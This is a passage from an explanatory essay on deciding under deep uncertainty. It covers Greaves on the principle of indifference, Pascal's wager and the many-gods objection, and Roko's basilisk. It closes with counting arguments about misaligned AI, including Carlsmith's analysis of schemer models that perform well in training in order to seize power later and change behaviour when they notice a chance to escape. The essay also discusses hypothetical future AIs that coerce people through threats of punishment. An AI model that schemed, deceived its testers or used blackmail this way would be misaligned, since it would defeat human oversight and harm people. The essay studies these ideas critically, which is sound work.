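Lenman objects to this step because the 0.5 came from the principle of indifference, which he thinks is false. Greaves agrees that her argument needs some version of the principle. But the book-on-the-shelf example refutes only the unrestricted version, and almost any true principle is a special case of some broader one that is false. She thinks a restricted version holds in the old lady's case, because every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator has a "precise counterpart, precisely as plausible as the original", in which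 walking on does.

Requiring a precise counterpart for each story also deals with the partition problem in such cases. If we split "helping leads to a dictator" into ten more detailed stories, we get ten matching stories about walking on, so the two sides remain equal. The uneven rows in the table break this requirement because each gives one penalising AI half of the initial credence and the other only a share of the rest.

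Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the restricted principle in general, and that we recognise the good cases by intuition. She keeps some version of it mainly because everyone already relies on one. Medical trial results change a person's credences only in combination with a prior, and statisticians usually begin with a "flat" prior, which spreads credence evenly. On this argument, a patient who rejected all indifference reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. That is a little overstated, because doctors often know how common a disease is and can use that as the prior, but it holds better for a new drug with no record.

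*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) makes a bolder argument, that we cannot defend the principle independently, but without it we would have to abandon practical rationality altogether. If so, consequentialists are no worse off than anyone else, though this would not show that the principle is true.

Lenman also held that knowing an action makes no difference is very unlike having no idea whether it is wonderful or terrible, and that we should not treat the two alike. They do differ, since a person who has no idea has a much stronger reason to look for more information and more cause to worry. But if no more information is available, the worry does not favour either action. The reasons we can see also don't become weaker because so much is hidden from us. As the MIT handout notes, a human life does not lose value because other lives are also at stake.

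One can accept Greaves's conclusion but doubt her argument for it. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, is sceptical of her appeal to indifference even in the simple cases, and suggests reasoning from objective chances. He compares the consequences of an action to balls falling through rows of pegs on a board. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but if you move the release point to the left, the whole pile at the bottom moves left. Likewise, we can know which of two actions has the better expected result without predicting what either will do. Small changes in when a person arrives at a pub make little or no difference to the chance that someone later conceives another Hitler, so that possibility hardly affects the comparison. This approach avoids the principle of indifference, but it depends on experience of how the world usually behaves,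 and we have no experience of AIs that do not yet exist.

### A test for two opposed hypotheses

Greaves's defence can be turned into a test for opposed futures. Suppose hypothesis H₁ would make one action better by *s*₁, and hypothesis H₂ would make the other action better by *s*₂. The pair then changes the difference in expected value between the actions by

P(H₁) × *s*₁ − P(H₂) × *s*₂.

Two opposed hypotheses cancel when the product of probability and stake is the same size for both. This could happen by coincidence, as when one has a probability of 0.2 and a stake of 50 and the other has a probability of 0.1 and a stake of 100. But we would need estimates of all four numbers to know that the products were equal, and we used indifference because we had no such estimates. Without them, we can conclude that the hypotheses cancel only if their probabilities match and their stakes match, and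 we can be justified in thinking that the probabilities match only if no evidence separates the hypotheses.

The test requires only that we compare our confidence in the two hypotheses, not that we assign a probability to either. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, tries to rescue the principle by applying it to such comparisons instead of to numerical credences. If the stakes are equal and we are exactly as confident in H₁ as in H₂, the two cancel, whether both are likely or both are unlikely.

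We can test a pair of stories by exchanging the two actions in one of them and asking whether the new story is just as plausible and matters just as much. Suppose a developer is choosing a random seed for a training run, an arbitrary number that sets a neural network's starting values. Seed 17 might produce a system that turns against its developers while seed 18 does not, or the reverse. Exchanging the seeds turns one story into the other, the harm is the same in both, and nothing known in advance favours either. The pair passes the test, so the developer can pick whichever seed is more convenient. One choice could still turn out far worse than the other, as with the old lady's crossing. But if a short trial run with seed 17 produces a model that deceives its testers, and a run with seed 18 does not, the pair fails because the two stories are no longer equally plausible.

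Two stories about an American pause in AI research support opposite actions but fail the test. In one, a pause persuades China to negotiate. In the other, a pause lets China take the lead. If we exchange the actions in the second story, *continuing* the research lets China take the lead, which is much less plausible. The original stories also describe different mechanisms, so different evidence bears on each. America's ninefold advantage in computing power, for example, is evidence against a quick loss of the lead but has little bearing on whether China would negotiate. The benefit of a treaty also need not equal the harm of losing the lead. The decision-maker therefore has to weigh the two stories and cannot assume that they cancel out.

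The two penalising AIs are harder to classify. Even if the penalties are equal, a powerful AI might have more reason to adopt one policy than the other. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager raises the same issue about rival gods.

### When the symmetry is not exact

Critics object that almost no real choice has the exact symmetry this reasoning requires. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple cases and harder ones fails. Even helping the old lady may not be a simple case. She might tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and they might grow up more inclined to help others. There is no equally plausible story in which walking past her makes them kinder.

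A small departure from symmetry can change which choice is better. If each of the 10,000 remote effects had a 50.01% chance of being bad instead of 50%, their total expected value would be −2. That would outweigh the certain good of 1, so helping would be the worse choice.

The best reply is that the principle concerns symmetry in the evidence. Nearly every real coin has some slight bias, but this gives us no reason to bet on heads unless we know which way the bias goes. Likewise, we could be sure that the remote effects of helping lean one way, but have no more reason to think they lean towards good than towards bad. If the chance of a bad effect is either 50.01% or 49.99%, and our evidence supports both equally, our credence averages 50% and the expected total is zero again.

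Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one action than after another, however unlikely it is in either case. Such an effect does not cancel, so the grandchildren's kindness is a small extra reason to help. The stories about dictators can still cancel, because the test applies to each pair of hypotheses separately and a single decision may involve many pairs.

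This reply works less well when a chain of effects raises a question that people really dispute. Kinder grandchildren may give more to charities that save lives, which again raises the unsettled question of whether a larger population is good. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and indifference cannot resolve it. The critics are probably right that many everyday choices involve some of it.

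A decision-maker might also settle for approximate symmetry. If two hypotheses have equal stakes *S*, and their probabilities differ by no more than *d*, the remainder after cancelling is at most *d* × *S*. With *S* at 100 and *d* at 0.001, the remainder is at most 0.1, which is small enough to ignore safely in most decisions. If *S* is a million, the same *d* allows a remainder of 1,000, enough to outweigh every figure in the payoff table for proceeding and halting. Approximate symmetry is therefore not enough for two futures that involve human extinction. The developer could still assign equal probabilities in the choice of seed, even with stakes that high, because it has no evidence about which seed is worse.

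## Future AIs that would reward or punish us in opposite ways

When the stakes are high enough, a tiny difference in probability can decide a choice. Defenders and critics of Pascal's wager have argued about such cases for centuries, and their dispute is the best guide we have to how to act when two possible future AIs would penalise people for opposite choices.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. He argued that everyone still has to live as though God exists or as though he doesn't, so we should ask which is the better bet. He never finished the argument, which survives as notes on two sheets of paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes several versions of it.

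In the simplest version of Pascal's wager, people who bet on God gain everything if God exists and lose nothing if he does not, so they can't do worse than people who don't. But a religious life requires sacrifices, and Pascal imagined an opponent who objects, "I may perhaps wager too much". His best-known version allows for those sacrifices.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
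| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The *f*s are ordinary finite values, such as the pleasures of a worldly life. Wagering for God means taking steps likely to produce belief, such as joining a religious community, since few people can believe something just by deciding to.

Let *g* be the probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be finite payoffs. Wagering for God has an expected value of *g* × ∞ + (1 − *g*)*f*₁, which is infinite for any *g* above zero. Wagering against God has an expected value of *g* × *f*₂ + (1 − *g*)*f*₃, which is finite. So it is better to wager for God, whether you put the chance that he exists at one in a trillion or at 90%.

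### Gods who reward the opposite choice

The *many-gods objection* to Pascal's wager is that other possible gods would reward other choices. Denis Diderot raised it in 1746, when he dismissed the wager with the remark that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". If there is any chance of a god who saves only Muslims, then becoming a Muslim also has infinite expected value, and the wager gives no reason to choose Christianity over Islam.

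Diderot's example doesn't help the unbeliever. The philosopher Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, points out that Christianity and Islam would each have infinite expected value, while unbelief would have only a finite one. Adding a generous god who saves everybody would make the expected value of unbelief infinite too. But Christians would then be saved if either the generous god or their own god existed, while unbelievers would be saved only if the generous god did. To offset this advantage, unbelievers need a god who saves only sceptics.

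| | God who saves Christians | God who saves Muslims | God who saves sceptics | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Choose Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Choose unbelief | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* describes the Professor's God, a similar figure who rewards people for humbly remaining sceptical when evidence is lacking and punishes those who took up religion out of self-interest. Unbelievers only have to admit that this god might exist, not believe in it.

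Rival gods are easy to invent. The philosopher James Cargile proposed one for every real number, each of whom prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. But these gods don't undermine Pascal's wager if they all save anyone whose belief is roughly right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, a rival god is a problem only if it offers an infinite reward and requires something incompatible with what Pascal's God requires. A hard case for the wager is Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

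### Two lottery tickets

Duncan calls the objection *ambitious* when critics claim that any non-zero chance of a god who saves sceptics is enough to defeat Pascal's wager. They borrow this reasoning from Pascal, who held that any non-zero chance of his God was enough to establish the wager. Duncan thinks the ambitious version fails, and uses an example of two lottery tickets to explain why.

An urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. The SAFE BET ticket pays a million dollars if you draw a black ball, and the LONG SHOT ticket pays the same if you draw the white one. Anyone would choose SAFE BET, and a bigger prize would only make the choice clearer. Yet if the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, so maximising expected value gives no reason to prefer SAFE BET. That is absurd, so the calculation must treat infinity incorrectly.

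Pascal's wager itself has this fault. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same infinite expected value as wagering for him outright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ignoring the question and going out for a hamburger also has infinite expected value, as long as there is some chance you will end up a believer anyway.

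George Schlesinger, a defender of the wager, proposed adding a rule that, when several options have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite prize. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, considers this rule plausible but ad hoc unless it follows from a general theory of preference, and develops a theory that compares outcomes by the ratios of their values. Duncan's simpler repair is to replace infinity with a finite number, *H*, far larger than the value of any worldly good. SAFE BET is then worth 0.999999*H* and LONG SHOT 0.000001*H*, so SAFE BET is almost a million times better.

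With *H* in the table, it matters how likely each god is. Let *P*c be the probability of the god who saves Christians and *P*s the probability of the god who saves sceptics. Let *f* be the worldly value that a person can expect to give up by choosing Christianity over unbelief. Christianity then has the higher expected value when

*P*c − *P*s > *f* / *H*.

Because *H* is enormous, *f*/*H* is almost zero, so in practice the better choice is the one the more likely god rewards. If *P*c is 0.00002 and *P*s is 0.00001, Christianity is the better choice by a vast margin, though both gods are extremely unlikely. Showing that *P*s is above zero is therefore not enough to defeat the wager.

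### Why Duncan thinks we cannot rank the gods

Duncan then defends a *modest* version of the objection, in which the wager fails because we cannot tell whether *P*c is greater than *P*s.

The New Testament is evidence for a god who saves Christians over one who saves sceptics, since no scripture describes the second. Duncan thinks this evidence is extremely weak because the Gospels contain inconsistencies and were written decades after the events by people who had not witnessed them.

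Moral considerations count against both gods. Duncan imagines a teacher who hands out sweets to every child in the class except one, because she dislikes that child's red hair. None of the children had earned a sweet, but the teacher has still done wrong. A god who denied people salvation because of innocent beliefs would make a similar mistake. If God must be morally perfect, Duncan puts the probability of such a god at a small fraction of 1% at most.

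The god who saves sceptics is a little less objectionable, however. Pascal addressed his wager to people without enough evidence for belief, and those who withhold belief are at least responding properly to the evidence, so a god who rewards them is rewarding a kind of virtue. There is therefore a weak scriptural reason on one side and a weak moral reason on the other, when both probabilities are already close to zero. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh the two reasons precisely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001%.

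Readers who trust the Gospels more than Duncan does will not accept this, and he admits that he has not fully argued for his view of scripture. He claims only that we cannot tell which of the two gods is likelier, not that they are equally likely. In that case, the wager gives us no reason either to believe or not to.

Duncan's discussion of flawed gods is more relevant to AI. A morally imperfect god might favour Christians for no good reason, so the moral argument does not make such a god less likely. But Christian scripture describes a perfect god and provides no evidence for a flawed one. Duncan concludes that we have no reason to think a flawed god who favours Christians is more likely than one who favours sceptics. A future AI is like these flawed gods, since no scripture describes it and we cannot assume it would be morally good.

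### When a possible penalty justifies helping

Let *p* now be the probability of a future AI that penalises people who did not help to build it, and let *q* be the probability of one that penalises people who did. The penalty is *S* in both cases, and helping costs *c*. Then:

- Helping has a certain cost of *c* and an expected penalty of *qS*.
- Refusing has an expected penalty of *pS*.

Helping is the better choice when *pS* is greater than *c* + *qS*, that is, when

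(*p* − *q*)*S* > *c*.

This has the same form as Duncan's condition, with the loss from helping in place of *f* and the penalty in place of *H*. It also covers rewards, because *S* is the difference between how the AI treats helpers and non-helpers. An AI that gives helpers a billion units and everyone else nothing affects the choice in the same way as one that takes a billion from people who did not help.

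Suppose that *S* is one billion and *c* is 100. Helping is better than refusing if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in ten million. If *p* is five in ten million and *q* is three in ten million, helping reduces the expected penalty by 200, which is more than *c*. If *q* were 4.5 in ten million instead, helping would reduce the expected penalty by only 50, and refusing would be better.

Nobody can estimate these probabilities that precisely. The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament was over 200,000 times as large as the difference that would decide this choice. The threat seems compelling mainly when someone leaves out *q*. The condition is then *pS* > *c*, and any *p* above one in ten million justifies helping.

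If the evidence about the two AIs is symmetrical, the principle of indifference makes *p* equal to *q*. The penalties cancel, and the known downside of helping is a reason to refuse. If instead there are reasons on both sides that we cannot weigh, as Duncan thinks there are for the two gods, we cannot treat *p* and *q* as equal. The possible penalties then give us no clear reason either to help or to refuse.

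The calculation also assumes that a person's choice does not affect which AIs will exist. Suppose a powerful AI has a 50% chance of existing if an influential scientist refuses to help and a 50.01% chance if she helps, and that one in a thousand such AIs would penalise non-helpers and one in a thousand would penalise helpers. If *S* is one billion, her expected penalty is 500,000 if she refuses and 500,100 if she helps. Helping is worse by 100, even before counting any money or effort she spends on it, because it makes an AI that could penalise her slightly more likely to exist.

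As with any opposed hypotheses, equal probabilities are not enough for the two to cancel if the stakes differ. When the AI that penalises non-helpers would impose *S*₁ and the one that penalises helpers would impose *S*₂, helping pays if

*pS*₁ − *qS*₂ > *c*.

Suppose an AI that punishes refusing and an AI that punishes helping each have a probability of one in a million (*p* and *q*), and their penalties are one billion (*S*₁) and 400 million (*S*₂). The expected penalty is 1,000 for refusing and 400 for helping. Helping also involves a loss of 100, but the total of 500 is still less than 1,000, so helping is the better choice. With these penalties, the expected penalties would be equal only if *q* were two and a half times *p*.

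The largest penalties the two AIs could impose may be similar, since an AI powerful enough to do terrible harm to one group could do it to the other. But the two AIs might not punish equally harshly. An AI that wanted to frighten people into helping would have a reason to threaten the worst it could do, whereas one that disapproved of reckless helpers might punish them only as much as it thought they deserved.

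People can also always describe an AI with a bigger penalty. Raising *S*₁ a thousandfold makes refusing look a thousand times more dangerous only if *p* stays the same and nobody raises *S*₂ to match. If both penalties are infinite, the comparison becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

### Roko's argument

The best-known AI of this kind comes from a July 2010 post by a user called Roko on the community blog LessWrong. It is now known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading the argument would supposedly put a person in danger.

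The argument depends on a puzzle about cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so two players who reason this way end up with $1 each. Suppose instead that you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. You will both make the same choice, so you will get $10 if you cooperate and $1 if you defect. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, still recommends defecting, because your choice does not cause your copy's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which takes into account that agents who reason alike will choose alike, even when neither affects the other.

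Roko noticed that this kind of connection might hold across time. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist later. Bob's program will make him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows the program exactly and is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave the money, even though Bob cannot yet do anything.

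Roko considered a benevolent AI built to pursue what humanity would want after moral progress. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible because of all the good it could do. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to human survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Roko thought it would particularly target people who had considered this very argument, because they could better predict what it would do.

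Roko concluded that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons in this way about humanity's values, because it would harm the people it was meant to serve. He was criticising one of Yudkowsky's ideas about what AI should aim at. Many people who retold the story took it as an argument for helping to build the AI, but Roko opposed building it and did not conclude that people should give their money.

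Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject on the blog for several years. The ban drew attention to the argument, and outsiders inferred that LessWrong's users believed it. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that the users did not generally accept it. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought Roko's version was obviously wrong, but worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. He also said he saw no benefit in spreading the idea.

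Newer versions of the basilisk do not assume that the AI is benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replaces Roko's AI with one that has a much simpler desire, tied to its own existence. This avoids Yudkowsky's objection to the original, that an AI that used torture and blackmail would not be friendly because they are contrary to ordinary human values. Like Duncan's moral argument against gods who punish innocent beliefs, his objection applies only to an agent assumed to be good.

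### Why an AI might not carry out the threat

The most obvious reply to Roko is that an AI would gain nothing by punishing people for past choices. Once it exists, it cannot make them build it any sooner, and the punishment would use up resources. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that causal decision theory is correct. But he noted that if two agents can have reason to cooperate because they reason alike, an AI might have reason to carry out a threat on the same grounds. The reply therefore holds for most AIs one might imagine, but it doesn't refute Roko on his own premises.

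Yudkowsky's next reply does not depend on causal decision theory. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and complied, and it then avoided the effort of punishing anyone. It would have a reason to follow through only if people knew it well enough to distinguish an AI that really would punish them from one that was bluffing. Alice can do this because she has Bob's exact program, but nobody has the program of an AI that nobody has designed. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for such blackmail, even if they tried.

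The strongest reply to Roko seems to be that a rough idea of an AI is not enough to give it a reason to punish anybody. A rough idea does support some predictions. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion program's moves, but can still be fairly sure that it would give up a pawn rather than its queen. In the case of the AI, though, a rough idea tells us only that it would like people to comply. That is equally true of an AI that would carry out the threat and of one that was bluffing, so our knowing it gives neither of them a reason to punish.

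People can also adopt a policy of ignoring such threats. An AI that knew they would never give in would have no reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky described a less absolute policy in a separate discussion of bargaining. If he thinks a fair share for the other person is $5, and that person demands $6 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets just under $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than their fair share.

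This reply is less secure for humans, because a person who has resolved to ignore threats may still give in when frightened. The resolution would not deter an AI that could predict this. No one has yet formally worked out which decision theories would resist blackmail in every case. Still, a threat is worth making only if it influences enough people, and hardly anyone has changed their plans because of Roko's basilisk.

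All three replies concern an AI that punishes people to influence them. They do not change the probability of an AI that punishes people because it thinks they deserve it, or because its makers built their own grudges into it.

### Reducing the probabilities and comparing them

The replies to Roko reduce *p*, and they also reduce *q* if the AI that penalises helpers would use threats in the same way. They can settle the decision without any comparison between the two AIs, because (*p* − *q*)*S* can never be more than *pS*. A person who is confident that *p* is below one in ten million should therefore refuse, whatever *q* is. But this conclusion depends on the size of the penalty. If the replies make *p* a thousand times smaller and someone then describes a penalty a thousand times larger, *pS* returns to its original value, unless the larger penalty is itself less likely.

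The many-gods objection compares the probabilities *p* and *q*, so it works even if neither is small. If they are equal and the penalties match, describing a larger penalty changes nothing. Like any argument from approximate symmetry, the objection is vulnerable because a slight inequality matters more as the penalty *S* grows.

The two kinds of reply can affect each other, because the replies to Roko may reduce one probability more than the other and so change which is larger. As an invented example, suppose *p* is 30 in ten million, with 29 from AIs that would punish people as a threat and one from AIs with a grudge. Suppose *q* is 10 in ten million, split evenly between threats and grudges. If *S* is one billion, helping reduces the expected penalty by 2,000. If the replies to Roko then remove 99% of the probability of threats but none of the probability of grudges, *p* falls to 1.29 in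 ten million and *q* to 5.05, and helping increases the expected penalty by 376.

### Attempts to break the symmetry

With a threshold of one in ten million, someone arguing that we should help needs only a slight reason to think *p* is greater than *q*, but that reason has to outweigh every reason to think the opposite. Defenders of Pascal's wager have faced the same task, and some of their arguments closely resemble arguments made about AI.

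William Lycan and Schlesinger appealed to simplicity, which scientists use to choose between theories that fit the data equally well. They claim that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the rival gods, because perfection alone implies all the other traditional attributes, whereas a god who loves a particular number needs extra details. In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb (1999) argues that these methods from empirical science do not solve the problem, although he thinks something else does. Saka also rejects the appeal to simplicity in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*.

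To argue that an AI with a simple desire to exist has the same advantage, one would have to show that motives with short descriptions are more likely to arise when people train AIs, and that a desire to exist leads to punishing people from the past. Roko's critics dispute the second claim. Even if both claims were shown, the desire could produce either penalty. People who help one project may make a rival project's AI less likely, so a rival AI with the same, equally simple desire would have the same reason to penalise them.

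One way around this is to look for something that all the possible AIs would want. Some of Pascal's defenders say that the wager at least supports belief in some god, even if it can't say which. The equivalent advice would be to support AI research in general, assuming that whichever AI eventually exists will be glad of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that belief in some god would still displease the Professor's God, and would prevent salvation in a form of atheistic Buddhism that requires a mind clear of such thoughts. General support for AI research has the same problem. An AI that cared about human safety might disapprove of people who hurried, and faster research would change which AI came first, to the detriment of any AI that slower research would have produced. A defender of the advice would have to show that these AIs are less likely than the ones that wanted general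 support, or would penalise people less.

Other defenders of the wager appeal to tradition. Jeff Jordan suggests that we may dismiss outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". James Franklin argues that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that educated Parisians knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the paganism of Greece, Rome and the Americas, and could easily have imagined others. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack 2012) defends the wager without using criteria from theological tradition.

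A long tradition can be evidence if it began with people who were in a position to know something, which is why Duncan counts the Gospels as at least weak evidence. The story of an AI that punishes non-helpers began with a 2010 blog post by someone who had no access to any such AI. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* discusses the story's debt to older religious arguments, which may partly explain why it seems familiar. That familiarity would be evidence about future AIs only if people's retelling of the story were somehow connected to how those AIs would behave.

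Sounding silly is also not a legitimate reason to leave the opposite AI out of the calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to defenders of Pascal who discard the less plausible gods before applying expected value to the rest. If the stakes are high enough for a very improbable AI to matter, its improbable opposite matters too.

A cleverer argument is that the threat's fame makes it more likely. A *focal point* is an option that people settle on without talking to each other because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station. Far more people have heard of the AI that penalises non-helpers than of its opposite, so a future AI that wanted to influence people in its past might adopt the threat those people already knew.

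But the friends go to the station because they both want to meet. People under threat don't want to cooperate with whoever is threatening them, and they do better if they can make the threat useless. The argument works only if the threat's fame makes people comply and the AI can tell that they complied for this reason. So far the story is famous mainly as something that people reject, which makes it a poor choice of threat. Its fame also has little to do with which AI will exist.

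The best of these arguments starts from the fact that people build AIs for a purpose. Most possible minds would be useless, and developers look for the few that can do valuable work. We therefore know something about future AIs that we don't know about gods. Many-gods reasoning about AI sometimes treats a future AI as a random draw from all possible minds, but given what we know, we have no right to assume that every AI has an equally likely counterpart with the reverse preferences.

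That shows the symmetry might fail, but not in which direction. The ability to write software or run a factory has no obvious connection with penalising either group. Someone would have to show that people's purposes in building AIs, or the ways training can go wrong, make one penalty more likely than the other. Either penalty could arise from ordinary motives. A company might want its AI to favour early backers, while a government recovering from an AI disaster might use its AI to find and punish those who had rushed the work.

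We can study companies and governments, so evidence might show that one of these outcomes is more likely. But the penalties would then be the size that companies and governments usually impose. If *S* were 10,000 instead of one billion and we still lost 100 by helping, helping would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded *q* by more than one percentage point.

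## Assigning probabilities to the motives of future AIs

Whether a future AI would penalise anyone depends on its motives, as does much of the danger in future A. Developers have no record of superhuman AIs' motives to help them judge whether a new system is misaligned. People who still estimate the probability of misalignment usually argue from the range of motives such a system could have, or from how existing systems behave in tests.

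### What "most possible goals" means

According to a popular argument, an AI could have any of an enormous number of goals, and very few of them are compatible with human survival, so it will probably have one that isn't. Whether this argument is convincing depends on what we count.

We could count goals described in words. A list might begin with "help people", "make paperclips" and "cover the Moon with staples", and nearly every goal further down would be useless or harmful to us. We could also count behaviours, where each behaviour specifies what the system would do in response to every possible input. Or we could count computer programs or settings of a neural network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does.

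Counting possible goals can give a different probability of a bad outcome than counting possible networks. Suppose a tiny network has three on-off switches as its only parameters, and so eight possible settings. Five settings produce a system that helps people, and the other three produce systems that make paperclips, staples and spoons respectively. Three of the four possible goals are bad, but only three of the eight settings lead to them. In real networks, too, many different settings can produce exactly the same behaviour.

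*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this to drawing a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is one third if we pick two random points on the circumference, one half if we pick a random distance from the centre, and one quarter if we pick a random midpoint. This is the partition problem again, and "random" has no clear meaning until we know what process draws the chord, which for AI is training. In the discussion below the essay, its author points out that hardly any of the DNA that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite easily.

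One reader objected that friendly AIs make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them, unless someone builds friendliness into the division. The author accepts that such counts are some evidence, but thinks they are weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers actually train AIs. That seems right. The objection shows that we would need to explain why an AI was friendly, and its training might provide the explanation.

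The word "misaligned" is also too broad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. We could be nearly certain that a future AI will be misaligned in some way like this and still think it very unlikely that it would accept the ruin of humanity to get what it wants.

### Why almost any goal is possible

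According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake). Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the examples of a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and then want it, but if the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee this.

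If the thesis is true, we can't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI safe. But the thesis gives no probabilities. A brilliant surgeon could want to harm patients, but we can't infer from this how many surgeons do. The thesis also allows for a superintelligent AI that wants only to protect people. To say which kind of AI is more likely, we need to know something about how people make AIs. Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire, but he sets this point aside to test the rest of the argument.

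### The counting argument for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training so that it can gain power later. Developers train a network by *gradient descent*, making many small changes to its parameters, each meant to improve its score, or *reward*, on the training tasks.

Developers might reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming will get a high reward if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, and with any of these goals it would collect the coins, because performing well might stop the developers from changing its goal and let it pursue that goal later.

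Far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so the *strict* counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. This is a better argument than saying that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars, because it compares only models that get a high reward, leaving out the poor performers that training eliminates.

But the strict argument also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring models, and Carlsmith sees no good reason to believe that. Even a modest tendency against schemers could outweigh their far greater numbers. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, and one step of gradient descent could halve the range of goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome those odds. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

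He gives more weight to a *hazy* version. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think that training will avoid them all. The number of ways matters somewhat. He wouldn't give much weight on these grounds to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that is one very specific motive.

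Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. His overall estimate of the probability of scheming is about 25%. This is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation, and was trained by standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. The estimate also reflects his doubts about whether scheming would work. For example, training might keep changing a model's goals however well it performed, in which case scheming would not protect them.

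### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to the false prediction that neural networks will nearly always *overfit*. A network overfits when it gives the right answers on its training data but fails on new data, and there are far more ways to do this than to learn the real pattern.

They use the example of a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. About 10^430,096,561 of them get all the training problems right. The share of these that also get at least half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet networks trained this way learn to add numbers they haven't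 seen.

Networks can also overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these bad networks were often close to those of good ones, but ordinary training still produced a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data. Training therefore doesn't sample at random from all the behaviours that fit the data. Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, and put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

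Carlsmith uses restaurants to explain why he still gives counts some weight. If we know only that Bob ate out, and his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Chinese food is a reasonable guess. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. In a reply to Belrose and Pope, he imagined a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 91% if all the restaurants are equally likely, and 33% if the three cuisines are. Carlsmith doesn't choose between these methods, but thinks it would be strange to be confident that Bob ate something other than Chinese food.

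Now suppose we learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. If we had counted venues, we would have wrongly guessed that he went to the cinema, but we learn little from that mistake about where he eats. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the fact that networks don't overfit is strong evidence against schemers only if training avoids overfitting and schemers for the same reason.

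They still differ mainly on this point. Unlike an overfitted network, a schemer would do well on new tasks for as long as doing so served its purposes. To extend their argument from overfitting to scheming, Belrose and Pope need some property that training favours and schemers lack. They suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also argue that networks are poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. That argument is weaker now that models can reason at length, partly by writing out their steps.

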